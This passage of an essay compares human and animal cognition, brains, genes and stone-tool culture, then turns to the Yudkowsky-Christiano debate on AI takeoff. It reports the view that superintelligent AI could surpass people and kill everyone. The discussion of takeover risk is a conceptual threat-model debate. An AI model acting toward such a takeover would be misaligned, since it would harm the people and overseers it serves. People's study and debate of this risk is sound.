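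French adults, French kindergarten children and unschooled Himba adults in Namibia all found the odd shape out much more easily when the shapes had right angles, parallel sides or symmetry. The baboons learned the task but showed no advantage for regular shapes, even after long training. A model that described shapes by exact geometric properties fitted the human results well, while a neural network trained to recognise images came closer to the baboons' results. The researchers suggested that people encode even a square symbolically, as something like "four equal sides and four right angles".

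*The language of geometry* had earlier reported a similar habit with sequences. Adults, pre-school children and members of the Munduruku, an Amazonian people with few words for shapes, predicted where a dot would appear next on an octagon. Their errors suggested that they were combining symmetries and rotations into nested rules. The study did not test other animals, so it is evidence that the habit is widespread among people but not that it is unique to them.

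In 2025, Philipp Schmidbauer, Madita Hahn and Andreas Nieder reported that two carrion crows also found the odd shape more easily when the others were regular. The crows had first learned to pick the odd one out among quite different pictures, then did the same with four-sided shapes. If the result holds up, humans are not the only animals that notice geometric regularity, even though baboons failed. The result doesn't show how the crows do it, and they might be relying on a useful visual habit, such as sensitivity to right angles, rather than a symbolic description. Two birds from one laboratory also can't show how common the ability is.

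### Calls, evidence and pretend juice

Three lines of research since 2025 have narrowed the gap between people and other animals in other areas. The first is on how apes combine calls. Mélissa Berthet and colleagues analysed 700 recordings of wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and noted the context of each call. They found four kinds of combination whose meaning came from the meanings of the parts. In three of the four, one call appeared to modify the other, much as "former" changes the meaning of "soldier" in "former soldier", which describes someone who is no longer a soldier. Cédric Girard-Buttoz and colleagues studied more than 4,000 recordings from 53 wild chimpanzees in Ivory Coast and found 16 two-call combinations, many of which seemed to change what the calls meant.

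Both teams inferred meanings largely from the circumstances in which the apes called, so they know less about what listeners understood. The combinations are also short. Many linguists think sentences require a speaker to join two elements into a unit and then join that unit to something else. In "Wendy ate marshmallows," for example, "ate" and "marshmallows" form a unit that then combines with "Wendy." A pair of calls could be the first step, but neither team found apes combining a pair with anything else to make a larger unit.

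The second line of research tests whether animals revise their choices when the evidence changes. Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues gave chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda a choice between two boxes, one of which held food. A chimpanzee might hear something rattle in one box and choose it, then see food through a window in the other. Most chimpanzees switched boxes when the new evidence was stronger and kept their first choice when it was weaker. In later experiments, they also changed their minds when they learned that the first clue was misleading, for instance because a stone had made the rattle.

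Judging that one piece of evidence undermines another seems to be the kind of higher-order comparison that Penn and colleagues say only humans can make. They could reply that a chimpanzee only needs to trust its eyes over its ears. Responses to the misleading clues are harder to explain that way, though an animal could still learn from experience that stones rattle.

In 2026, Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye published a study of pretence in Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with people using printed symbols. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, then pretended to tip one out. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the cup that still held pretend juice about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected from guessing. When he could choose between real juice and pretend juice, he usually took the real juice, so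 he was probably not just mistaken about what the cups contained. He did about as well with imaginary grapes.

Kanzi was one animal with a very unusual life, and he died in 2025, so nobody can test him further. His score of two-thirds is also well short of what an older child would manage. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that no ape can keep track of a situation it knows is unreal.

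### More of everything

Cantlon and Piantadosi note that other researchers have named many separate faculties as the key to the human mind, including imitation, joint attention, recursion, geometry and an understanding of other people's beliefs. They call these "silver bullet" theories and point out that they cannot all be right about which faculty was decisive. A faculty for grammar also would not explain why people are better than other animals at making tools. In addition, adults have to learn most of these abilities.

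Their alternative is that humans inherited a larger capacity to store information and to pass it between memory, attention and learning, without needing any new mental component. If so, humans should do better even at tasks that have nothing to do with language or society, and they do. In one such task, an animal sees three objects and finds food under the odd one. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to get 90% right, and monkeys took 3,508. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five took about 203 trials, and six-year-olds took about 96.

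People also remember more, and for longer. They can learn more than 2,500 new pictures in about five hours, while baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000. On a test of how long each item in a list is remembered, pigeons forget about three times faster than monkeys, and monkeys about three times faster than people, so pigeons forget about nine times faster than people.

The same limits seem to affect language in apes. In one project, a child and a bonobo grew up using the same symbol keyboard from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 meaningful units to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than it produced. It could distinguish an instruction to put water in the coke from one to put coke in the water, which requires attention to word order. It had trouble with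 longer requests that named two things at once, such as one to give someone both peas and sweet potatoes. This pattern fits a short memory better than a missing faculty for grammar, because a short memory would mainly affect the longer requests, while a missing faculty should have made word order difficult too.

*The prefrontal cortex* reviews evidence from the front of the brain and reaches a partly similar conclusion. Monkeys and people share the basic processes behind planning and decisions, but working memory is much more developed in people. But the review also describes changes in how the human brain arranges these functions, so it only partly supports an account based on capacity alone.

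### How a larger memory could lead to a new rule

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that being able to remember more could help give rise to mathematics, because a learner who can hold too few things at once cannot detect some rules. For example, a learner who retains only A, AB or ABA has no evidence that AB repeats. Once it can retain ABAB, it can detect the repetition, replace the four letters with the rule "AB, twice", and use that rule to continue the sequence.

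The researchers tested this idea on a computer model that looks for the shortest rule able to produce a sequence, using a small set of operations such as repeating, reversing or pairing. For most short sequences, no rule was shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner would do best to memorise it. Rules became useful only when the model could hold more than about four or five items. The exact number depends on the operations built into the model, since a very short instruction for "repeat" would make repetition useful with less memory. Whatever the number, extra memory can let a learner find a rule that applies to sequences of any length.

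Counting may depend on a gain like this. Children first learn what "one" means, then "two" some months later, then "three" and "four", each as a separate fact. Later they see that the next word in the list always stands for one more object. To notice this, a child has to connect four things, two neighbouring words and two neighbouring quantities. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that analogies and the simplest nested sentences also require connecting four things. A child who knew only a few number words can then, in principle, count to any number.

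Language then increases the capacity that made it possible. Someone who knows the word "hundred" doesn't have to think of ten tens, and someone who knows "aunt" doesn't have to work through a small family tree. Each word leaves room to think about something else, which makes more words easier to learn. By one estimate, people absorb an average of 2,000 bits of information about word meanings every day from birth to adulthood, or about 13 million bits over 18 years. Chimpanzees benefit from symbols in a similar way, but they acquire far fewer of them. Those with tokens for "same" and "different" learn to compare relations more easily.

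Developmental studies fit this account. Among children aged three to five, the ability to relate several things at once explained 80% of the age-related differences in how well they understood false beliefs. In Ferrigno and colleagues' bracket study, on which Cantlon and Piantadosi both worked, children who remembered digits better nested brackets more often, though memory explained only 17% of the variation. Both findings are correlations, so a third factor such as vocabulary could contribute to them.

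Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem about computers whose memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*) as their input of *n* symbols gets longer. Such computers can recognise only "regular" patterns, which a machine with a fixed number of states can check. Checking whether the opening and closing brackets in a text balance needs memory that grows with log *n*. For a million symbols, log *n* is roughly 20 bits and log(log *n*) is roughly 4, so a little more memory lets a computer recognise a different class of patterns.

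The theorem has limited relevance to apes because it concerns how memory grows with the input, and every brain has a fixed limit. Even people lose track after very little nesting, as in "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed". Under the theorem's definition, unaided humans and macaques are in the same class. People can handle deeper nesting by writing things down, but they first have to understand the rule well enough to know what to write.

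### What a single-faculty theorist can reply

Faster learning might be a result of the difference between people and other animals rather than its cause. A six-year-old who already has the idea of an "odd one out" only has to discover that the game uses it, while a chimpanzee without the idea has to build the right habit from thousands of rewards. If so, Penn and colleagues would expect the difference between 96 trials and 2,208, so the result is consistent with both accounts.

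Some of the relational experiments seem to support them. If baboons fail because they can't hold enough items in mind, two icons should be easier than sixteen, but the baboons did worse with two. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that a small capacity made the baboons fall back on judging variety, and that more icons made the variety easier to see. That answer is reasonable, but it makes capacity an indirect explanation, and it needs an independent reason to think two pairs of icons are too much for a baboon.

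Chimpanzees' memory is another difficulty for the theory. After a year of practice, some could remember the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people could. With six, they got 65% right, against 80% for people. If four items are enough for analogy and nested grammar, it isn't obvious why these animals lack both. Remembering five locations may be easier than relating four things to one another, which adults also find hard. But then the theory needs a measure of the harder ability, and Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that information capacity is difficult to measure directly. Until someone can measure it separately, researchers risk inferring a low capacity from the same failures it is supposed to explain.

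Dehaene, who worked on the shape experiments, proposes that several circuits in the human brain have become attuned to nested tree structures, each for its own domain, such as language, mathematics or music. One kind of structure could then account for many abilities, which would answer the objection that a single faculty cannot serve both grammar and mathematics. Tree structures may have emerged first in specialised circuits, perhaps for navigation, and later evolved more general uses.

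*The language faculty that wasn't* takes a position between the two sides, arguing that people handle nested sentences with a general skill at learning sequences, picking up one construction at a time as they gain experience of a language. Like Cantlon and Piantadosi, it holds that grammar needs no faculty of its own. But it treats sequence learning as having evolved to an unusual degree in humans, a narrower change than a general increase in capacity.

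People outperform other primates on almost every basic measure of learning and memory, which is strong evidence for a quantitative difference. The evidence that this difference is enough to explain abilities such as language is much weaker. It comes from models and from correlations in children, and neither shows that an ape with a better memory would begin to talk. Penn and colleagues identified a real pattern in what animals find hard, but later results have made it difficult to defend their claim that animals cannot do these things at all. In their response to commentators, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) concluded that their hypothesis was closer to Darwin's views than to those of many of their contemporaries, so part of the dispute may be about how large a difference of degree can be before it should be called a difference of kind.

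### Why failures are hard to interpret

If no simpler strategy explains an animal's success, the success shows that its species can do the task, but not that it does the task the way a person does. The ancestors of crows and primates split more than 320 million years ago, and crows have no layered neocortex, the sheet of tissue that mammals use for much of this processing. If crows really can nest brackets, brains can acquire the ability in more than one way.

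An animal can fail a test for many reasons besides lacking the ability. It may be bored, full or wary of the experimenter, or it may have learned the wrong lesson from its training. In Ferrigno and colleagues' first test, macaques did not generalise a nested pattern, but after an average of 1,795 more trials per list, two of the three monkeys began to favour nesting. Wasserman (2008) argues in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* that nobody yet knows which early experiences prepare children for relational thought, and that animals might do better if researchers could give them those experiences.

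Long training creates its own problem, because it gives an animal more opportunities to find a shortcut. Children come to the laboratory with years of experience of words, toys and pictures, but in a test on a single afternoon the effects of that experience are counted as part of being human. Jessica Cantlon, describing the bracket study for Carnegie Mellon University, contrasted what people do spontaneously with what other primates can learn to some degree. That difference is real, but it is hard to tell from behaviour alone how much of it comes from the brain and how much from childhood experience.

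Comparing species also means comparing many things at once. A chimpanzee differs from a child in memory, upbringing and interest in other people, as well as in whatever special faculty humans may have. Researchers cannot enlarge a chimpanzee's memory while leaving the rest of it unchanged, so they cannot test whether more memory alone would lead it to use grammar.

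## Brains, genes and the archaeological record

Evolution enlarged the brains of human ancestors, though it changed much else at the same time. Fossils, genes and stone tools give some idea of how large the biological change was and how long its effects took to appear.

### Three times the neurons

A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams (roughly 400 cubic centimetres in volume) and a human's about 1.5 kilograms (roughly 1,400). Weight is a poor guide to ability, since a cow's brain weighs about as much as a chimpanzee's, so the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted neurons instead. According to SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved*, she mashed preserved brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei were intact, stained the ones from neurons, and counted a sample under a microscope. Every neuron has one nucleus, so she could work out the brain's total from the sample.

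Brain size grows faster with neuron count in rodents than in primates. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) reports that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times larger, whereas a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times larger. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which is what the primate trend predicts for its size. The same trend predicts 28 billion for a chimpanzee. By this measure, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain with about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's.

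The factor of three is uncertain. The human figure of 86 billion neurons is an average from four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that such a small sample is compatible with a true average from 73 to 99 billion. A second team's counts from five elderly women suggest 61 to 73 billion. The chimpanzee figure of 28 billion is a prediction rather than a count. Dividing the human extremes by it gives a ratio between 2.2 and 3.5. The anthropologist Robert Barton told SAPIENS that he wanted more data before accepting the primate trend, because Herculano-Houzel had studied only about a dozen of several hundred primate species.

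The location of the neurons also matters. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human average. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The rest of the elephant's brain had about 6 billion, whereas the human cerebral cortex alone has about 16 billion, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

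### Old connections made stronger

The connections between a brain's parts can also change. Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas*, compared brain scans of 30 people, 23 chimpanzees and eight macaques. They described each point on the brain's surface by its connections to 18 bundles of nerve fibres that all three species have, then looked for human points with no close match in the other two species. These points were concentrated in the temporal and parietal lobes, at the side and towards the back of the brain, in regions associated with language and social thought. The researchers take this as evidence against theories that credit human uniqueness mainly to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

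Much of the difference came from the arcuate fascicle, a bundle that connects language areas in the frontal and temporal lobes. *Cross-species cortical alignment identifies different types of anatomical reorganization* reports that the growth and shifting of brain areas can predict where several other bundles end, but not this one, so something more than enlargement must have changed it.

One branch of the bundle runs to the middle temporal gyrus and helps people put phrases together. Until recently, researchers thought only humans had it. Becker, Eichner and colleagues (2025), in *Long arcuate fascicle in wild and captive chimpanzees*, scanned the brains of 20 dead chimpanzees in much finer detail than earlier researchers had, and found the branch in all of them. In the chimpanzees' left hemispheres, it was about 14 times weaker than the neighbouring branch, which links hearing to vocal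 movements. In people, it was about six times stronger than that neighbour. The ratio between the two branches therefore differs between the species by a factor of about 90. These figures measure how easily software can trace a path through a scan, so they do not mean that people have 90 times as many fibres.

A direct connection from the motor cortex to the nerve cells that control the voice box is a better candidate for a new part. *Five Breakthroughs* lists it among the features that other primates lack. But it can't be essential to language, because deaf people have full languages that don't use the voice.

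Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains in organisation as well as size, though the best-studied change in organisation strengthened an existing connection. A ninetyfold shift in such a key connection is harder to call modest than a threefold increase in neurons, which may count as modest, even if the shift is only a difference of degree.

### Genes that build a larger cortex

Small genetic changes may be enough to make a brain larger. Early in development, progenitor cells divide to make more progenitors, which later produce neurons. If the number of progenitors doubles with each round of division, two extra rounds are more than enough to triple the number of neurons. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small variations in gene regulation may have contributed to the size of the human brain in this way, by prolonging growth before birth.

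Biologists have found several genes that could have had such an effect. One is *ARHGAP11B*, a partial copy of an older gene. Only humans and their extinct relatives have the copy. A single-letter change in its DNA altered its protein, which causes one class of progenitors to multiply. In 2015 Wieland Huttner's laboratory in Dresden put the gene into mouse embryos, and some of them developed folds in the cortex, which is normally smooth in mice. In 2020 his group and colleagues in Japan reported that marmoset fetuses with the gene grew a larger, more folded cortex. The researchers did not let the marmosets develop to birth, partly for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how they would have behaved.

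The *NOTCH2NL* genes, which two teams described in 2018, are also partial copies found only in the human lineage. They delay progenitors from turning into neurons, so more progenitors build up first. People with a missing or extra copy of the stretch of chromosome that contains these genes often have unusually small or large heads, but that stretch also contains other genes.

The third example is a gene that may affect the voice rather than brain size. *NOVA1* helps nerve cells edit the RNA copies of their genes before making proteins from them. Nearly everyone alive has a version that differs by one amino acid from the version in Neanderthals and other mammals. In 2025 Robert Darnell's team at Rockefeller University reported that mice with the human version called differently from ordinary mice, both as pups separated from their mothers and as adult males courting females. Only six of the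 650,058 people in a genetic database lacked the human version, and nobody knows whether those six had any difficulty with speech.

None of this shows that any of these genes caused language. *ARHGAP11B* is probably about five million years old and *NOTCH2NL* three or four million, so both existed long before brains reached their modern size, and Neanderthals had them too. The *NOVA1* variant is recent enough to set modern humans apart, but a change in mouse vocalizations is very weak evidence about grammar. Humans and chimpanzees differ at roughly 35 million single letters of DNA, and researchers have tested only a tiny fraction of them. Even a gene that the human brain needs might not produce language in an ape that lacks the other human changes.

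### Larger brains and simple tools

Scientific American describes a general rise in skull capacity over about six million years, with most of the growth in the last two million. That is slow by most standards, but not by evolution's. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) measured the complexity of stone tools made during part of that period.

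The researchers broke each method of making a stone tool into distinct steps, such as preparing the edge of a stone before striking it, and counted how many the method needed. They drew the steps from a list of 33 described in Paige and Perreault's *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*. To estimate what a toolmaker could manage without inherited knowledge, they used tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, experiments with people who had never worked stone, and random flaking. This baseline ran from one to six steps, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). The comparison covered 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology*.

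The table sets their results beside Herculano-Houzel's estimates of neuron numbers, which she calculated from the sizes of fossil skulls.

| Period | Estimated neurons | Steps to make a tool |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 27–35 billion in *Australopithecus* and its relatives, 50–60 billion in early *Homo* | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 62 billion in *Homo erectus* | 4–7 |
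| Since 600,000 years ago | 76–90 billion in *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 5–18 |

The number of neurons roughly doubled between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, yet tools were hardly more complex than what an untrained person could work out alone. They became significantly more complex than that only after about 600,000 years ago. Paige and Perreault conclude that human ancestors depended on cumulative culture by then at the latest.

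The 18-step tools may have appeared later than 600,000 years ago, because the last row covers a very long period. The sample includes tools from Greenland and the Americas, which only modern people reached. Stone is also a small part of any toolkit, and most wood, hide and string has rotted. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* measures complexity by how the steps depend on one another instead of how many there are. It finds four nested levels of action in striking a flake by the oldest methods and six in a later method, in which the toolmaker first prepares the edge.

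Other evidence supports a similar date. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest signs of cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. In experiments, modern people struggle or fail to learn how to make many of that period's stone tools alone or just by watching. Toolmakers had also begun fixing stone points to wooden shafts, which meant preparing several parts separately and then joining them.

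Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that people forgot how to make simple stone tools. Toolmakers may have taught one another without a break for more than a million years. But if a beginner can discover the method alone, repeated reinvention could have left much the same record.

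Brains and tools both changed after 600,000 years ago, so the table cannot show which change drove the other, though each probably contributed to the other. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about six kilocalories a day, so the human brain uses about 516, a quarter of the body's total. She thinks cooking may have provided enough energy for so many neurons. Knowledge of fire, passed from one generation to the next, could then have helped supply the energy for a larger brain.

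### The long wait for writing

The period after brains reached their modern size is more informative. The oldest fossils usually assigned to *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. The earliest shell beads date from roughly 140,000 years ago, and people at Blombos Cave in South Africa were engraving patterns on ochre by about 75,000 years ago. Farming began some 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. About 96% of the species' history had passed before anyone farmed, and more than 98% before anyone wrote.

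A late change in the brain could in principle explain the delay. The skulls from Jebel Irhoud were longer and lower than modern ones. According to a 2018 study by Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz, the brain reached its present rounded shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Some biological change may therefore have helped produce the earliest art and ornaments.

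A genetic change cannot easily explain farming or writing. People invented both independently in the Americas, whose inhabitants had been separated from those of western Asia for thousands of years before farming began in either place. A mutation that arose among the first farmers of the Middle East could not have reached Mexico. Children whose grandparents had no writing also learn to read as other children do. The capacity for farming and writing must therefore be much older than either practice.

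Cumulative culture fits this delay well, because each invention depends on earlier ones that someone had to make and pass on. But culture was not the only influence. Farming appeared in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, when the climate became warmer and steadier. People may have known enough about plants to farm them long before it was worth the effort.

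### What Tasmania lost

If achievements depend on accumulated knowledge, a society should be able to lose them without any change in its members' brains. Tasmania is the best-known possible example. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia roughly 12,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the islanders had a much smaller toolkit than people on the mainland. They did not make bone tools, although archaeologists have found bone tools in older layers there, and they had stopped eating scaly fish nearly 4,000 years earlier.

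In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained this by population size. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and most fall short, but a few happen to do better. If one learner in a thousand improves on the master, a population of 4,000 has a 98% chance of producing at least one improvement in a generation, while a population of 400 has a 33% chance. Below a certain size, improvements are too rare to offset copying errors, and complicated skills decay. Lewis and Laland's simulations produced a similar decline by making individual skills easier to lose.

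Critics dispute both the history and the model. Giving up fish may have been sensible if seals and shellfish provided more food for the same effort, and archaeologists disagree about how many of the missing tools the islanders had ever used. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on the risks of their environment than on population size. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* defines complexity as how closely the parts of a technique depend on one another, and under that definition population size matters much less in the models.

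Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that small populations lose skills. But on either account, toolkits changed a great deal while brains did not. Anyone who judged the abilities of modern human brains by the tools of 200,000 years ago would have badly underestimated them.

### Thinking while the language areas are quiet

Culture on this scale depends on language, but in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue that people don't reason in words. If they are right, language did not bring about the breakthrough in reasoning, at least not by giving people words to think in.

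Some of the evidence comes from brain scans. Volunteers read sentences and strings of made-up words, and the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences form each volunteer's language network. When the same volunteers then do sums, hold patterns in memory or solve puzzles, other regions become active but the language network hardly responds.

People with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, provide a stronger test than brain scans, which cannot show whether a quiet region is necessary. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who had lost most of their grammar. They could not reliably tell who did what to whom in sentences where the roles could be swapped, such as one about a man killing a lion. Yet they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve sums with brackets. Other people with severe aphasia can play chess or work out what someone else believes.

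All these people had used language for decades before they lost it, however, so they cannot show what a mind that never had language would be like. Nicaraguan homesigners come closer to that case. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported in 2011 that four adult homesigners, who earned and spent money among people who could count, still made mistakes when matching sets of more than three objects. This agrees with the Pirahã results but is harder to attribute to a culture with little use for numbers.

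Language therefore seems to matter more for learning exact number than for using it later. The Americans who did badly when verbal interference stopped them from counting had nothing to write with, whereas Varley's patients used written digits. Once people have learned one system of symbols for exact quantities, they can apparently use another.

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) reaches a similar view from the study of children and animals. He argues that minds model the world and plan actions before they have words, and that language then greatly extends what these models can do. Mice, for example, have no language and brains about a thousand times smaller than ours, but they are still hard to catch. On this account, language was a breakthrough because it let people combine ideas in new ways and learn from others, including past generations. It did not create reasoning,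 and it would have been of little use to a species that had no thoughts worth sharing.

### Five ways to organise a brain

Language was also not the first change of this importance, since it comes last in the list of major transitions that Miles took from John Maynard Smith, who compiled it with Eörs Szathmáry. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, apply the same idea to nervous systems. They look for changes in how information flows through a brain, because these alter which abilities can evolve later. They propose five:

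1. Decentralised. A hydra, a tiny relative of the jellyfish, has a net of nerves but no brain, and each part responds to what is nearby.
2. Centralised. A flatworm has a simple brain that combines information from several senses and sends commands to the whole body.
3. Recurrent. In an insect's brain, signals loop back to earlier stages. They can stay active for a while, which lets the insect connect events separated in time.
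4. Laminated. In vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives, many such loops work in parallel and influence one another. This helps an animal predict the results of an action before taking it.
5. Reflective. Human brains can represent their own way of working through a task and change it, much as a program can rewrite its own code.

According to Barron and colleagues, a transition may bring no new ability at first. A brain with loops can use the same neurons several times instead of growing more of them, so natural selection could favour loops just because they save energy. Descendants would only later evolve the kinds of memory that loops make possible. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal is speculative, because brains do not fossilise. But it describes how a modest gain in efficiency could make a large change in ability possible without seeming important at the time.

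The five transitions give almost no basis for estimating when another will occur. The first nervous systems are perhaps 600 million years old, so the average is one transition every 120 million years. At a steady rate, the chance of another in the next thousand years would be about 1 in 120,000, but nothing suggests that the rate is steady, and the estimate could apply only to evolution. The number five also depends on how a transition is defined. Barron and colleagues mention a scheme by the philosopher Daniel Dennett with four kinds of creature, and *Five Breakthroughs* proposes a different set of five.

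The series shows that changes in organisation have repeatedly made new kinds of learning possible, but not that another such change is due. Jellyfish, flatworms and insects have flourished for hundreds of millions of years without making the next transition, and Barron and colleagues describe their transitions as branches of a tree rather than rungs on a ladder. Each transition also has drawbacks. For example, a central brain integrates information better than a net of nerves, but one injury can destroy it.

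Reflection might be the last step of this kind. A mind that can reorganise its own thinking does not have to wait for evolution to do it, as the invention of writing and proof showed. But humans can reflect on only a small part of what their brains do, so a mind that could reorganise much more of itself could be a further step.

The neuroscientist Atsushi Iriki goes further, suggesting that artificial intelligence may bring about a third phase transition in the history of the human brain by pushing human thought to the threshold of a new form of language. In his account, the first transition was the appearance of the primate cortex, which gained new areas as it grew. In the second, human ancestors began to reshape their surroundings, which reshaped their brains in turn, and this process replaced natural selection as the main force changing the brain. Two transitions are very little to extrapolate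 from, and Iriki does not know what the new language would be like.

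## What the human case implies for AI

Writers on AI have long used the difference between humans and chimpanzees as evidence about machines. According to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, Yudkowsky drew the comparison in 2017 to answer the AI researcher François Chollet. The argument goes like this:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains differ little.
2. Humans have achieved vastly more than chimpanzees.
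3. A small change to a mind can therefore have a vast effect.
4. A small change to an AI system may therefore have a vast effect too.

### The missing pieces

The fullest recent version of this argument is in the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans and chimpanzees have the same main brain structures, and that humans have no extra "engineering" module to explain the Moon landings. They mention some differences in wiring and humans' more developed prefrontal cortex, but consider size the main difference.

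Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know which change was decisive in humans. It may have been the ability to communicate, a grasp of abstract concepts that made communication worthwhile, or something nobody has thought of. It may also have been a mixture in which every part had to be good enough before the whole would work. This last possibility matters most for AI, because a system could be ahead of early humans in most respects and still lack one part, such as long-term memory or continuous learning. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention the ability to build better AI systems, and say there could be a dozen candidates for the missing piece.

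A list this open is compatible with almost any outcome. If developers gave AI systems a good long-term memory and nothing dramatic followed, some other deficit could still be holding the systems back. The argument would be easier to test if its supporters said beforehand which deficit they thought mattered most and what should change once it was gone.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main conclusion, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on thresholds. They say that for this to happen, AI only has to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. Thresholds affect how much warning there would be. By their account, our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to cover the rest, so anyone who had waited for the halfway point to start preparing would have had only two days.

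Premise 1 is roughly right about the number of neurons but less clearly right about how the brain connects them. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, a human's cortex, the brain's outer layer, would cover four sheets of typing paper if flattened, and a chimpanzee's would cover one. But the article calls a purely quantitative explanation incomplete and credits human intelligence mainly to the refinement of some specialised ability, such as language. A supporter of the analogy can accept this, since refining one ability may still be a small change to the whole brain. AI developers would then have to find the equivalent refinement, however, and making a model four times larger might do very little.

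Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have about four times as many as chimpanzees, yet the earlier increase had no comparable effect. The post presents this as part of Yudkowsky's case because it suggests that most increases bring modest gains while one has a transformative effect. The comparison also suggests that brain size alone was not enough to produce human abilities.

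### Selecting for usefulness

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He can accept that a small change had a vast effect on apes, but he rejects the inference that the same would happen with AI. An ape's survival depends very little on making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so natural selection put little pressure on those abilities, even if simple changes would have improved them greatly. Natural selection also doesn't favor traits for their future benefits, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know, although their group may gain enormously.

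Once these abilities began to help individuals survive, selection could improve them quickly, so the result looked sudden. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expects them to make the easy improvements as they go. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it hires salespeople, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. A company that had cared about profit all along would have had no such leap left to make.

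Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this in an online exchange. Yudkowsky held that the human case reveals something about minds, whatever natural selection was favouring at the time. Relatively few genes changed in the human lineage, and none of those changes was for metallurgy or nuclear physics, yet brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also build a nuclear power station. He inferred that some small improvement to an ape's brain opens up many fields at once, and wrote that designers can "move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

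Yudkowsky also denied that a mind with 95% of the human design should have even 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees can't drive cars even at ten times the human accident rate, and they haven't flown a spaceship even a tenth of the way to the Moon. But a human who grew up without other people's knowledge wouldn't do these things either, even with a brain just like an astronaut's. So chimpanzees' lack of spaceships doesn't show how much of the difference is in the brain. He did accept that people needed some added thinking tools, which could spread much faster than genes.

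Yudkowsky conceded that progress towards general ability should look somewhat different when developers are aiming for it, and he described GPT-3 as general in a "weirdly shallow" way. He also found it very plausible that the first AI able to learn anything would be weaker than a human, as Christiano expected, because developers would accept a slow and expensive system to get that ability early. But he thought this left open what would happen when they ran the same system with a hundred times the computing power. Christiano concedes about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff, meaning a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, according to Astral Codex Ten.

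Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement is hard to settle by watching AI improve. Christiano expected AI in any given field to reach roughly human level and then take about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact. He predicted that coding assistants would start out poor and improve gradually, but Yudkowsky also expected weaker systems to come first, so this pattern fits both views. Christiano's more distinctive forecast is that the world economy will double within four years before it ever doubles within one. Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep much of AI's early effect out of the economic figures.

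A sudden leap in a field where many companies were already spending heavily would be evidence against Christiano's view, because he expects large surprises mainly where few people have tried. Near-term evidence against Yudkowsky's view is harder to identify because, as he told Christiano, his more confident claims are about what happens after AI is well beyond its present stage. Astral Codex Ten, though sympathetic to parts of Yudkowsky's case, concluded that the chimpanzee example should not carry much weight.

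### What developers might overlook

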